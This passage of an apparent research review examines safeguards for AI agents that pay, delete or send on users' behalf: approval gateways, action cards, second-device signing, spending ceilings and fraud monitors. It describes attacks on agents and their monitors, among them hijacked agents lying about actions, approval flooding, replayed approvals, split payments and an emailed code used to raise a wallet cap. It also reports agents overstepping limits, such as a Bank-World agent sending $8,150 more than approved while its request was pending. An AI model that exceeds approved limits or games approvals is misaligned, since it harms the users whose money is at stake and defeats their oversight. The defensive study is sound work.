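For payments, the design does bound losses. Over any period, the agent can spend at most the total that Ruth's phone has signed for, plus whatever the policy lets it spend without asking. This holds even if she believes everything the agent tells her. The bound requires that she registered her own passkey, that every payment goes through the gateway, and that nobody has compromised the gateway or her phone. The proof concerns a model of the protocol, so a programming error in the gateway could still let the agent exceed the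 bound.

No such figure exists for a deletion. The card can identify the storage volume that the agent would delete, and the gateway will stop it from deleting any other. But the loss depends on what the volume contains. At PocketOS, an exact and accurate request to delete the volume could have looked ordinary to someone who thought it held test data.

### Tests against agents that lie

Kodathala and colleagues used programs with fixed rules and assumed error rates in place of human participants. Their results therefore show how the design performs with a given kind of approver, but not how often real people would catch an attack.

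The results are clearest for attacks that happen after approval. In scripted tests, a hijacked agent tried to replace the details of an approved action, use an approval twice, or extend a standing permission to a new recipient. These attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but never against the gateway. This is expected because the gateway runs only what it has stored, and the approver's attention makes no difference at that stage.

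The approver matters much more when the agent lies about what it is doing. The researchers tested this with 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each pair combined a user's task with an attacker's, and the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task while requesting the attacker's action.

| What the approver sees | Attack success if the approver compares the display with the task | Attack success if the approver believes the agent |
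|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| The gateway's card, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The gateway's card alone | 3% | 5% |

The simulated approver in the middle column checks every detail against what the user's task requires, which is more than any person would do. The remaining 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

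The approver in the last column gains nothing from an accurate card when the agent's explanation is beside it. A designer could remove the explanation, but then the approver would not see a legitimate reason for an unusual payment. Hiding the explanation until the approver asks for it, as Kodathala and colleagues do, seems a reasonable compromise, though it would not protect an approver who always opens it.

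Real people probably fall between these two extremes. Hossain's volunteers approved 43% of unsafe requests even when they saw the exact details, although some of those requests were dangerous only because of earlier steps. An accurate display makes a good decision possible, but the 3% figure is not a reliable estimate for human approvers.

### Language models as approvers

Companies increasingly let a language model approve an agent's requests, which avoids interrupting anyone. Unlike the simulated people, these approvers could be tested directly. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 models from nine companies the user's request and one proposed action, and asked each to approve or deny the action. The test cases included 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, such as an unusually large payment the user had asked for.

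The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card, and every model improved. In most of the attacks they still missed, the agent had substituted a plausible value, such as a similar-looking recipient. The agent's explanation did little harm here, since removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

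The improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. The models refused none of these requests when they saw the agent's description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the card displayed it. In 88 of 103 refusals, the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could cause similar refusals if it displayed a file's internal name or a half-filled template.

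These rates determine how much an approval is worth. As before, suppose that one request in 100 is unsafe. An approval from the agent's description reduces the risk only to 0.7%:

(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 1.00) ≈ 0.007.

With the card, the risk falls to about 0.02%:

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.84) ≈ 0.0002.

Out of 1,000 requests, the model would refuse about ten unsafe ones and 158 harmless ones. At the 2% rate, it would refuse about 20 harmless ones. Somebody has to review these refusals, and if most are false alarms, that person may start approving the requests without looking.

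The 98% figure also comes from only 23 attacks, which the researchers wrote by hand. Showing that a model misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied attacks without a miss. An attacker with access to the same model could try many versions in private and use only one that works. Every customer relying on that model would then be vulnerable to the same trick, whereas human approvers at different companies would be less likely to make identical mistakes. Microsoft's design doesn't accept a language model's decision in place of a required human one.

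### How existing tools handle approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten *agent runtimes*, the software that developers use to run agents and pause them for approval. They tested nine by running them and checked the tenth by reading its code.

Eight approval mechanisms could be tested for whether they tied an approval to the exact action that ran. Three passed, and a fourth passed unless an attacker could write to its session database. The other four let someone change the action between approval and execution. In five cases, an approved action could run twice if someone restored an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry date or unique number of its own.

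The researchers were able to test repeated requests in seven runtimes. None of the seven limited them, and in five, a single agent turn produced 20 requests awaiting approval. As far as the researchers could tell, no runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could check. The audit covers default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. But switching on approvals does not by itself ensure that the action a company approves is the one that will run.

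A signature does not tie an approval to an action if it leaves out terms that matter. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that pay with stablecoins. An agent's mandate may name the merchant, the order, the amount and the company that submits the payment, but the program that moves the money enforces only the details that the wallet signed, which may not include all of these. In a sample of 26,653 payment authorisations on the Base blockchain, 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signature redeem the authorisation. This finding does not show that anyone lost money.

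You et al. found that a payment can be tied to an order by including the order's terms in the unique number that the wallet signs. Restricting who may submit the payment sometimes requires a separate program to receive the money. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) considers the same problem and concludes that users need to know what a signature allows other people to do, which the details on their screen may not show.

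### What a second device and request limits add

Confirming actions on a separate phone made no measurable difference to the attacks in the study. Kodathala and colleagues compared it with a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 comparisons in the scripted tests, and in all of the AgentDojo tests. The other three differed because only the phone version had a button for allowing similar actions in future.

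For the approver who reads the main details but sometimes misses a change, that button reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to 0%. For a careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval also covered later actions.

The experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone, because the simulated attacker never took over the computer's display. An agent that controls the display can show Ruth a false card and press the button itself. The phone also provides the signature that an outsider can check. Whether the phone is worth the trouble depends on how likely the agent is to gain control of the computer and whether anyone will later need proof of the approval.

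Flooding the approver with requests remained a serious problem. Without limits, a hijacked agent that could send up to 30 bad requests in a session always got one approved. The gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

If a person misses one bad request in five, and the misses are independent, an attacker who sends three requests has a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of getting at least one approved. With thirty requests, the chance is more than 99%. Stricter limits on the number of requests reduce this chance, but even a single request would succeed 20% of the time.

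Asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the dangerous actions. In a simulation where each request made the approver less careful with the next, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent had to ask about everything and in 62% when it never had to ask. When it had to ask only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so we can't tell from these figures which policy is best. The results still show that approvals cannot limit what an agent does without asking, including making a large payment split into small ones.

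### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem without using a second device. Its system protects people who let an agent use a web browser, where a malicious page can mislead both the agent and its user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation that copies the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft. The Verifiable Action Card instead reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It displays them in the browser's own window, which the page cannot alter, and marks any recipient or amount the user never mentioned. "Deny" is the default. If the user approves, the browser checks the recipient and amount again as it sends the form, and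 stops if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the system on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, using several language models. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and never with the card. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation. The card did not wrongly block any legitimate tasks.

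Ordinary confirmation did poorly, which shows how little human approval helps when the page controls the description. The 0% result is less informative about people, because the user was again a program, and it refused every action that the card marked as risky. The test therefore shows that the software recognised every attack in this set, but a real user might ignore the warning. Some models also had very few trials, and one had only seven. The set includes a page that changes the recipient after approval, but Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of such changes to future work.

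The system assumes that the computer and the browser are trustworthy. That assumption may be safe if the agent only controls a web page through the browser, but it might not be if the agent can also run programs on the computer.

### Inalienable human approval

Breckenridge and colleagues assume the opposite, that the agent controls the user's entire computer. They call an approval *inalienable* if a service can tell that it came from a human even when the agent has that control. Their wallet tests show why this matters, although the agents in those tests needed only access to an inbox, not control of a computer.

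They prove that no approval system can achieve this if the person can reach the service only through the compromised computer. Everything the person would see or send passes through that computer, so the agent can imitate the person from the moment the account is set up, sending the service whatever a genuine user would have sent. The service receives the same messages in both cases, so if it accepts the real person's approval, it must also accept the agent's.

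A device outside the agent's control can break this symmetry only if it shows the person something the agent cannot read or receives something from the person that the agent cannot forge. It also needs a similarly protected channel to the service. In practice, the service needs evidence from the manufacturer that a genuine device created the key, because otherwise the agent could register its own key.

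Many familiar security products do not meet these conditions:

- A security key without a screen requires a physical touch, but the compromised computer tells the user what the touch will approve.
- An authenticator app's six-digit code can approve any action while it is valid, and an agent that sees the secret at set-up can generate its own codes.
- Apps that send a notification to approve usually give the service only a yes or no, without evidence about the key that it can check.

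Some hardware wallets with their own screens could meet the conditions with a special app. Breckenridge and colleagues also built Countersign, an app for ordinary phones. It displays the action, requires a fingerprint or face scan for each approval, and signs with a key held in the phone's secure hardware. The service checks evidence from Apple or Google that the app and the key are genuine.

This requires trusting the phone instead. If an attacker has altered the phone's operating system, it could show one action and sign another. Apple's evidence does not show whether this has happened, and Google's may not show changes made since the phone last started. Android once had a feature that let secure hardware draw the approval screen, which would have avoided most of this problem, but Google dropped it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

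Countersign is also designed to stop people from handing their approvals to the agent. An employee who has to approve every wire transfer might find this tedious enough to give the agent the key. Countersign's hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, so the employee cannot do this and later blame the agent. The employee can still approve everything without reading it, a problem that Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

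| | Kodathala and colleagues | Irshad and colleagues | Breckenridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person approves | A web page on a phone | The browser's own window | A phone app or a device with a screen |
| What the design trusts | The gateway, the phone and the approval page | The computer and the browser | The service, the phone's software, and Apple or Google |
| What it protects against | A compromised agent, including its computer | Malicious web pages and a misled agent | An agent that controls the computer, and people who try to delegate approval |
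| What the tests measured | Attacks on simulated people and 15 language models | Attacks with a simulated user | How often agents bypass an emailed code, but not attacks on Countersign |

Breckenridge's proof that a separate device is necessary assumes that the agent controls the computer's display. Kodathala's experiments, in which a phone added nothing measurable, left the display intact, so the two results are compatible. The browser's card may be enough for an agent that only fills in web forms, but an agent that can install software and read its owner's email needs an approval channel on a separate device.

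### When the approved action is the wrong one

Requiring an exact match does not stop an action when the reason for approving it no longer applies. If Ruth's supplier postpones the oven after she has approved the deposit, the gateway will still pay it.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, offers a partial remedy. An approval should expire, after 15 minutes in the slides' example, and should include the conditions that the person relied on, which the software should check again just before acting. Ruth's approval could include "delivery by Friday", and the payment would stop if the supplier's order page showed a later date. Rechecking works only for conditions that somebody thought to include and that software can check.

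Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from, to catch cases like the auditor's file, in which earlier steps make an ordinary-looking action wrong. If the agent creates a report from confidential records, the monitor treats the report and any copies as potentially confidential too. It does not rely on the agent's account of its actions. If its record of where the contents came from is incomplete, the monitor reports that it cannot determine whether the action is safe.

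The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions automatically, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly less legitimate work. The monitor can only help with rules the user has stated, such as "send summary totals only". If it misses a violation, the approver receives an accurate description of an ordinary-looking email and has no reason to refuse.

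## Limits on what an agent can do without fresh approval

A user can approve the wrong payment even with every technical safeguard in place, and agents take many actions without asking for approval. Limits set in advance help in both cases because they do not depend on anyone judging a request correctly. A $500 spending limit stops a $5,000 payment whether the agent misread its task or an attacker hijacked it.

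A *soft limit* sends any action above it to a person, who may wrongly approve it. A *hard limit* blocks any action above it, and nobody can raise it during a task. Only a hard limit still bounds losses when the agent and the approver are both wrong. Many proposed designs for agents use soft limits, so they bound only the losses from actions the agent takes without approval.

### Who has to enforce a limit

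An agent can exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a customer-service agent asked for a refund above the company's limit. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, six language models issued the refund in 54 of 60 trials. No such refund went through in 60 trials when software between the agent and the refund tool rejected anything above $500. The researchers work for the company that makes this software, and they tested a simulated version of it. Some models also struggled with the steps before a refund, so some trials may not have tested the limit.

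An agent can exceed its limit even when no attacker is involved. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of tests in a simulated bank, one agent had a manager's approval to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800 and asked for a new approval. It saw that the request was still pending and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The payment system accepted the transfer, which was $8,150 more than anyone had approved, and would have done the same for an agent with worse reasons. The manager approved the larger amount about three minutes later.

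*Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a declared spending bound from one that software enforces. The budget's owner should be able to see the maximum cost before the agent starts. That figure is reliable only if enforcing it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

| Limit | Who can enforce it against a hijacked agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The service that accepts the credential | Misuse within its scope |
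| Expiry | The same service, using its own clock | Anything the agent does before then |
| Revocation | Every service that accepts the credential | Anything the agent does before someone revokes it |
| Allowed payees | The bank, wallet or gateway that sends the money | Bad purchases from an allowed payee |
| Ceiling per action | The bank, or the service that carries out the action | Many small actions |
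| Aggregate limit | Whoever can count the actions taken by every route | Small losses that continue for months |
| Lifetime budget | The bank or wallet that holds the money | Losses within the budget, and harm other than spending |

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Circle itself enforced the spending cap on its wallet, but agents that could read the owner's email used an emailed code to raise it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a human to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a fingerprint or face scan.

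### Credentials for one task and a short time

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) explains how this can happen. The user may have given the application permission to make purchases weeks earlier. Its access token is still valid, so the retailer completes the sale. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent provider, so the retailer cannot enforce it.

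Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into a signed rule, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the rule, and the retailer would check it at checkout. This would stop the purchase even though the application's general permission is still valid, but only at retailers that agree to check such rules.

Many connections to other services are also too broad. For example, a user might ask for a summary of one email thread, but the email connection lets the agent read the whole mailbox. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) would limit the agent's access to that thread while it does the task. Each permission, which Tallam calls a capability, specifies a resource, an operation, any conditions and an expiry time.

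When authority passes along a chain, from a person to an agent and then to other agents, the last agent can use only the capabilities that every link holds:

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Here *K*₀ is the set of capabilities the first principal granted, and each later *K* is the set the next agent received. If a bank customer authorises access to their own account, no agent further down the chain can use that authority to reach another customer's account. An agent also cannot give another agent a capability that lasts longer than its own. Tallam tested the software that makes these decisions but has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

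Credential expiry helps most when nobody notices an attack. If a credential lasts one hour, a hijacked agent can use it for at most an hour. This protection disappears if the agent can renew the credential by itself, so renewal should require something outside the agent's control.

Revocation can end access sooner, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and by then it may be too late to stop some payments. Once a wallet has signed a cryptocurrency payment, the agent may be able to submit it later. *AESP* therefore keeps counting a signed payment against the budget even if it has not yet appeared on the blockchain.

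A list of allowed payees limits where an agent can send money. If Ruth's bank let her agent pay only the accounts on such a list, the agent could not send her oven deposit to a scammer's new account. The list should identify payees by account number, since a scammer can easily copy a supplier's name. The list protects her less if it includes a large marketplace, where an attacker could have the agent buy gift cards.

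### A ceiling for each action

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a simple rule for agents that deal with customers. The agent may carry out an action *a* alone only if

*v*(*a*) ≤ *κ*,

where *v*(*a*) is the size of the action's consequence and *κ* is the ceiling for that agent in that setting. Anything larger goes to a human approver. With a ceiling of $200, an agent could issue a $150 refund by itself, but a person would decide on a $250 one.

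The ceiling applies however confident the agent is. Some systems stop a model when its internal signals suggest uncertainty, but a model can misread a customer's request and be confident in its mistake. The ceiling would still limit the resulting loss. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the agent's development team to review the ceiling. They also recommend a lower ceiling for agents that act directly than for agents that only draft actions for a person to confirm.

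A ceiling on each action does not limit the total. An agent limited to $200 per payment can still pay out $10,000 in 50 payments. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent payments on blockchains, points out that checks on individual transactions can miss repeated payments, split payments and payments timed to avoid a limit.

Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add an aggregate ceiling *K* on the total value of the agent's actions over the most recent period, such as the past day. If the total exceeds *K*, the agent loses its authority to act alone until someone has reviewed what happened. A company should also watch the combined total for agents built on the same language model, because one faulty update could affect them all. Ten agents with daily limits of $1,000 could together lose $10,000 in a day.

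Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack that split a payment into small pieces. In their scripted trials, the attack succeeded every time without an aggregate limit and never succeeded with one. The limit also applies to their "allow similar" permissions, each of which has its own expiry date, total value and maximum number of uses. Once the agent reaches the aggregate limit, the user has to approve the next action even if one of these permissions covers it.

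### Splitting a payment across different tools

An agent may be able to pay out money in several ways. Suppose a support agent needs approval for any refund above $100. It could instead give the customer several small account credits or a free upgrade worth $300, and a limit on the refund tool would not count either.

Tallam ties approval to the capability an action uses, whichever tool the agent chooses. Refunds, credits and upgrades with a monetary value would all require a capability called "disburse-value", so the same approval rule would apply to each. Tallam applies the same idea to information. A rule about emails to outsiders would not cover adding an outsider to a meeting, even though the calendar invitation reveals the meeting's details. A rule about transmitting information outside the company would require approval for both.

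This works only if somebody has recognised what each tool can do. If the company adds a gift-voucher tool and nobody labels it as paying out value, the agent can use it to get around the rule. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway always requires approval for unfamiliar tools.

Tallam's rule would also require a person to approve every $2 credit. That prevents splitting, but it could produce so many requests that the approver stops reading them. A company could instead let the agent issue up to $500 a day in refunds, credits and upgrades combined without approval.

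### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

Under Kodathala and colleagues' design, an agent can spend whatever the user has approved, plus whatever the policy lets it spend without asking. An aggregate limit makes it possible to calculate the second amount.

Suppose the agent can spend at most *B* without approval in each window of length *w*, and someone stops it after time *T*. The number of windows is *T*/*w*, rounded up, so

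unapproved loss ≤ *B* × ⌈*T*/*w*⌉.

The default policy in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway lets an agent spend $200 or take five actions in a 600-second window, whichever limit it reaches first. A day has 144 of these windows, so the agent could spend $28,800 a day, or $201,600 a week, without approval.

These totals are surprisingly large for a policy that sounds strict. A ten-minute window mainly slows the agent down, which helps only if someone is watching. Adding a daily limit and a lifetime cap changes the result considerably. The extra limits in this table are illustrative:

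| Time until someone stops the agent | $200 per ten minutes | With a daily limit of $1,000 as well | With a lifetime cap of $5,000 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 day | $28,800 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 week | $201,600 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| 30 days | $864,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |

Only the lifetime cap (last column) limits the total loss even if nobody ever notices the attack. Under the other limits, losses keep growing until someone detects the attack, so bounding them requires an estimate of how long detection will take. One way to enforce a lifetime cap is to give the agent a separate account that holds only $5,000 and has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

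The calculation assumes, among other things, that the attack begins at the start of a window. If the windows are fixed, an agent could spend $200 just before one ends and another $200 just after the next begins. An attack lasting exactly a day could then overlap 145 windows and cost $29,000. A rolling limit, which always counts spending over the previous ten minutes, avoids this problem.

Every way the agent can spend money must also count towards the same limit. If Ruth's agent can pay with a card stored in her browser as well as through the gateway, the $200 limit does not cover the card payments. *T* has to include the time it takes to stop the agent after someone notices the problem. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a person could hardly have intervened.

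The formula bounds the loss only if the action has a price and the loss does not exceed that price. It covers a $200 payment that goes to a thief, but not the cost of missing a rent payment because the money was gone. For actions without a price, Kodathala and colleagues' default policy still sets a limit of five actions per ten minutes and requires approval for deletions and emails to new recipients. Under that limit, an agent could still send 720 emails a day to familiar recipients without approval, and the formula does not bound the losses from those emails.

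The first-payment check makes theft harder than the formula alone suggests. The default policy requires approval for any payee the user has never paid before, so an attacker would have to move the $28,800 through payees the user has already paid. The formula is still useful as a maximum because it allows for an attacker who finds such a payee to use.

### Counting every payment once

An aggregate limit is only as reliable as the software that counts the spending. *Provable Authority* gives the example of a company's agent with $5,000 left to spend that month. Two $4,000 payment requests arrive at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the $5,000, and the company pays $8,000. *Provable Authority* avoids this by reserving the money as part of the check, so the first request reserves $4,000 and leaves only $1,000 for the second.

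The same thing can happen when an agent passes work to another agent. If each can spend the full $500 budget, together they can spend $1,000. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, reduces the first agent's allowance by whatever amount it gives the second. An early version also accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave another −$100 would have increased its own allowance by $100. The developers fixed this, but the error shows that a loss bound depends on the counting software being correct.

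Checking after an action is weaker than checking before it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, notes that tools which check afterwards can let one overspending call through in each session. Suppose an agent with a $200 budget has spent $199 and makes another payment. If the tool checks only afterwards, the payment goes through whatever its size. A $100 ceiling on each payment would keep the total below $300, but without such a ceiling the aggregate limit would not bound the loss.

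Some costs are unknown until an action has finished, such as the price of a long answer from a language model. *Agent Contracts* (2026) concludes that an outside monitor can strictly limit the number of calls an agent makes, but can enforce a cost ceiling only approximately. Software on the user's side cannot bypass limits set by the AI provider, but these limits are less precise because they usually cover a whole account. *Token Budgets* recommends using them as an outer limit, with a separate budget for each agent inside it.

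Several policies for the same agent can together allow more than intended. *AESP* permits a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. A company might have an everyday limit of $100 per payment and add an emergency policy that allows up to $1,000. Unless the emergency policy has narrow conditions, the agent can make $1,000 payments at any time.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

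Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts some of these limits into its signed mandates. If the user is present, they see the purchase and sign a mandate for that cart. If the agent will shop later, the user can sign an *open mandate*, which sets conditions such as a budget, a currency and a list of allowed merchants. The merchant and the payment company can check the agent's purchase against those conditions.

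Suppose Ruth signs an open mandate for baking tins with a budget of $300, and her agent buys one set for $250 and then another at the same price. The total is $500, but each payment is below $300, the signature is valid and nobody has altered the mandate. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference software accepts both payments unless the company that builds AP2 into its product keeps a running total of purchases.

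Whoever calls the software has to supply the record of past use. If the agent supplied it, an attacker could make the agent report that it had spent nothing, so the record needs to come from the payment company or another party outside the agent's control. Kodathala and colleagues consider this a problem for the companies that implement AP2, not a break in the signed mandate. Ruth would still find it hard to tell whether her $300 limit applied to each purchase or to all of them combined.

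A valid mandate, like a delegation credential, does not prove that the user wanted the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines how false product information or messages from other agents can influence an agent before anyone signs. A strict budget in the mandate would still limit the cost, which is one reason to set the budget before the agent starts shopping.

### When the limit has changed

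A limit can also fail because the agent uses an old figure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of a procurement agent with a spending limit of $20,000. The company reduces the limit to $10,000, but the agent never checks it again. If the agent then orders $15,000 of equipment, the order is within the old limit but $5,000 over the new one. The supplier may be able to hold the company to the order.

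*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents notice such a change. In one case, a supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy document sets the limit at 100,000 but allows later notices to change it. A notice issued ten days before the request reduced it to 50,000. The agent should register the payment and send it to the finance manager, but an agent that reads only the first document would approve it.

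A more careful agent would help, but storing the current limit in the payment system and checking it when the money moves would be safer. If an agent with outdated information then tried to exceed the limit, the system would refuse the payment. Reid and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation before the company commits itself. This works only if the person or system that confirms the order looks up the current limit.

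### A spending limit is not permission to spend

Agents sometimes treat a budget as approval for any cost within it. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave web agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or signing up for a job. Each site showed a clear warning sign before the final step. Agents using six language models completed the harmful action in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

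In many cases, the agents had noticed something wrong. One agent questioned and then paid a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rental price. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment cases, or 23%. They did so in only 3 of 360 cases that involved passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

When agents went ahead despite a concern, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee or a private payee. Others stopped, saying that the same request did not authorise them to accept the website's terms. The reasons agents gave may not be the real causes of their behaviour. Wu and colleagues found no clear association between an explicit budget and going ahead after a concern, so there is little reason to think leaving out the budget would make agents safer.

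The weakness is at least concentrated in payments, where a spending limit can contain the loss. A $200 limit would not stop an agent from paying an $8 "activation fee" for a fake job, but it would stop the site from charging $2,000. A list of allowed payees could block the fee too. The user could also set a budget for the full price, including fees, from a named seller, and have the payment system enforce it.

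### What limits cost in usefulness

*APEX* (2026) measured spending by agents that pay for access to online services. A spending policy reduced the total by 27.3%, or $150. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded under the policy, which the paper attributes to deliberate blocking of requests that exceeded the budget. But blocking a request for data the agent needs can leave the user's task unfinished, and these figures don't show how many of the blocked requests were worthwhile.

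Soft limits can preserve more of an agent's usefulness because a person can approve exceptions. With Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, agents completed all 97 harmless test tasks and needed an average of 0.75 approvals per task. But the approvers were simulated and always available, whereas a real agent that reaches its limit at night may have to wait until morning for approval.

Other restrictions modestly reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that prevents untrusted content from controlling where an agent sends data. Agents completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it. In *ScamWorld*'s tests with three models, a one-sentence warning to check for scams reduced harmful actions by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. The warning seems well worth including, but an agent can ignore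 it, so it cannot support a loss bound.

A spending limit disrupts an agent's work least when normal spending is predictable. If Ruth's agent usually spends $300 a week on flour and butter, a weekly limit of $400 will rarely interrupt it, though the limit is far below the $20,000 her account may hold. The same limit would interrupt it often before Christmas, when she buys twice as much. She could approve a temporary increase with an end date, which would be safer than keeping an $800 limit all year. Companies can also set limits according to the loss they could afford, but they would need to estimate the losses their agents could cause.

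### Why a money limit does not work for disclosure

Confidential information has no price that software can add to a running total. An agent might send one email containing a restaurant's opening hours and another containing all its customers' addresses. Each email counts as one action, so Kodathala and colleagues' limit of five actions per ten minutes would allow the agent to disclose every address in its first email, unless another rule required approval.

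Aldridge and Krawciw suggest placing non-monetary actions on a severity scale that each institution defines for itself. The scale can help the institution decide which actions need a person's approval. But if it gives a minor disclosure one point and a serious one ten, a limit of 20 points does not set a maximum loss in dollars. Whoever sets the scores also has to anticipate what a recipient could do with disclosed information, including by combining several pieces that look harmless.

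*Bounded Agents* uses separate ceilings for things that money does not measure well, such as the total reach of an agent's actions, the number of irreversible effects and the sensitivity of the data. Software outside the agent tracks these quantities, and the ceilings can only become stricter when the agent passes work to another agent. A company could use the ceiling on data sensitivity to prevent an agent with access to public documents from opening medical records.

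Tallam proposes a stricter rule for confidential files. Once an agent has read one, it loses permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. A hijacked agent could then read the file but not email it to an attacker, even if the email looked harmless. The rule would also stop an agent from reading a confidential contract and sending the supplier a legitimate question about it, unless a person approved the message. The company would need to prevent the agent from saving the contents in its notes and sending them in a later session.

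An agent that can only read the web can still send data to an attacker's site, because a request for a web page can carry confidential text in the page's address. Kodathala and colleagues do not count reading towards their aggregate limit, and they exclude leaks through permitted reading from the attacks their design is meant to stop.

The most dependable limit is on what the agent can read. If its credential gives access to the records of only 200 customers, it cannot disclose those of the other 50,000, no matter who controls it or what anyone approves. This caps the number of records that can be exposed. To calculate a maximum loss, the company would also need to know the most that exposing any one of those records could cost.

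## Detecting, delaying and undoing a wrongly approved action

A spending limit caps the loss from a wrongful payment, but the principal's actual loss often depends on what happens in the next few hours. Suppose Ruth approves a $2,000 payment to a scammer at nine on Friday morning, and her bank releases the money at noon. If she notices the mistake at eleven, she can cancel the payment and lose nothing, but if she notices at three, she needs another bank to send the money back. By Monday, the scammer will probably have emptied the receiving account.

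A monitor could help Ruth discover the wrongly approved payment sooner, her bank could hold it for longer, or a recall procedure could still work after the weekend. These measures depend on one another. A three-hour hold doesn't help if nobody looks at the payment until evening, and an alarm within seconds is too late if the transfer is final immediately, as most cryptocurrency transfers are. OpenAI's early guidance on agents therefore recommends that actions people review only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

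### Flagging actions the user probably did not intend

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose an *oversight layer*, which consists of a monitor that detects when somebody should intervene and an interface for intervening. They base the idea on credit card fraud detection. A similar monitor could stop a hijacked agent from draining its user's bank account. They doubt that the market will supply enough oversight layers, because an AI company that earns money from transactions may not want to help users limit them.

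Wrongful actions are also rare, which makes even a good monitor wrong most of the time. Suppose one action in 10,000 is wrongful, and a monitor flags 95% of the wrongful actions and 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are wrongful and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate actions. The probability that an alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

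or about one in 106. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, finding one wrongful action takes about 27 hours of work.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. Visa reports that 65% of merchants wrongly flag 2% to 10% of legitimate customers. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, about one alarm in 212 would be real.

Better detection hardly helps, since even catching all 100 wrongful actions would leave about 100 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make one alarm in 12 real. Another option is to monitor only the riskier actions. If one in 200 large payments to new payees is wrongful, about a third of the original monitor's alarms on those payments would be real, but the monitor would miss any wrongful action outside that group.

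Tests on simulated payments suggest that a monitor is more likely to miss attacks by compromised agents than attacks by impostors. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, trained a model on synthetic card transactions and added invented agents with spending limits and permissions. The system caught more than 99% of attacks in four categories, including impostor agents and purchases outside an agent's permitted scope. It caught only 72% of attacks by compromised agents, which have valid credentials and may stay within their limits.

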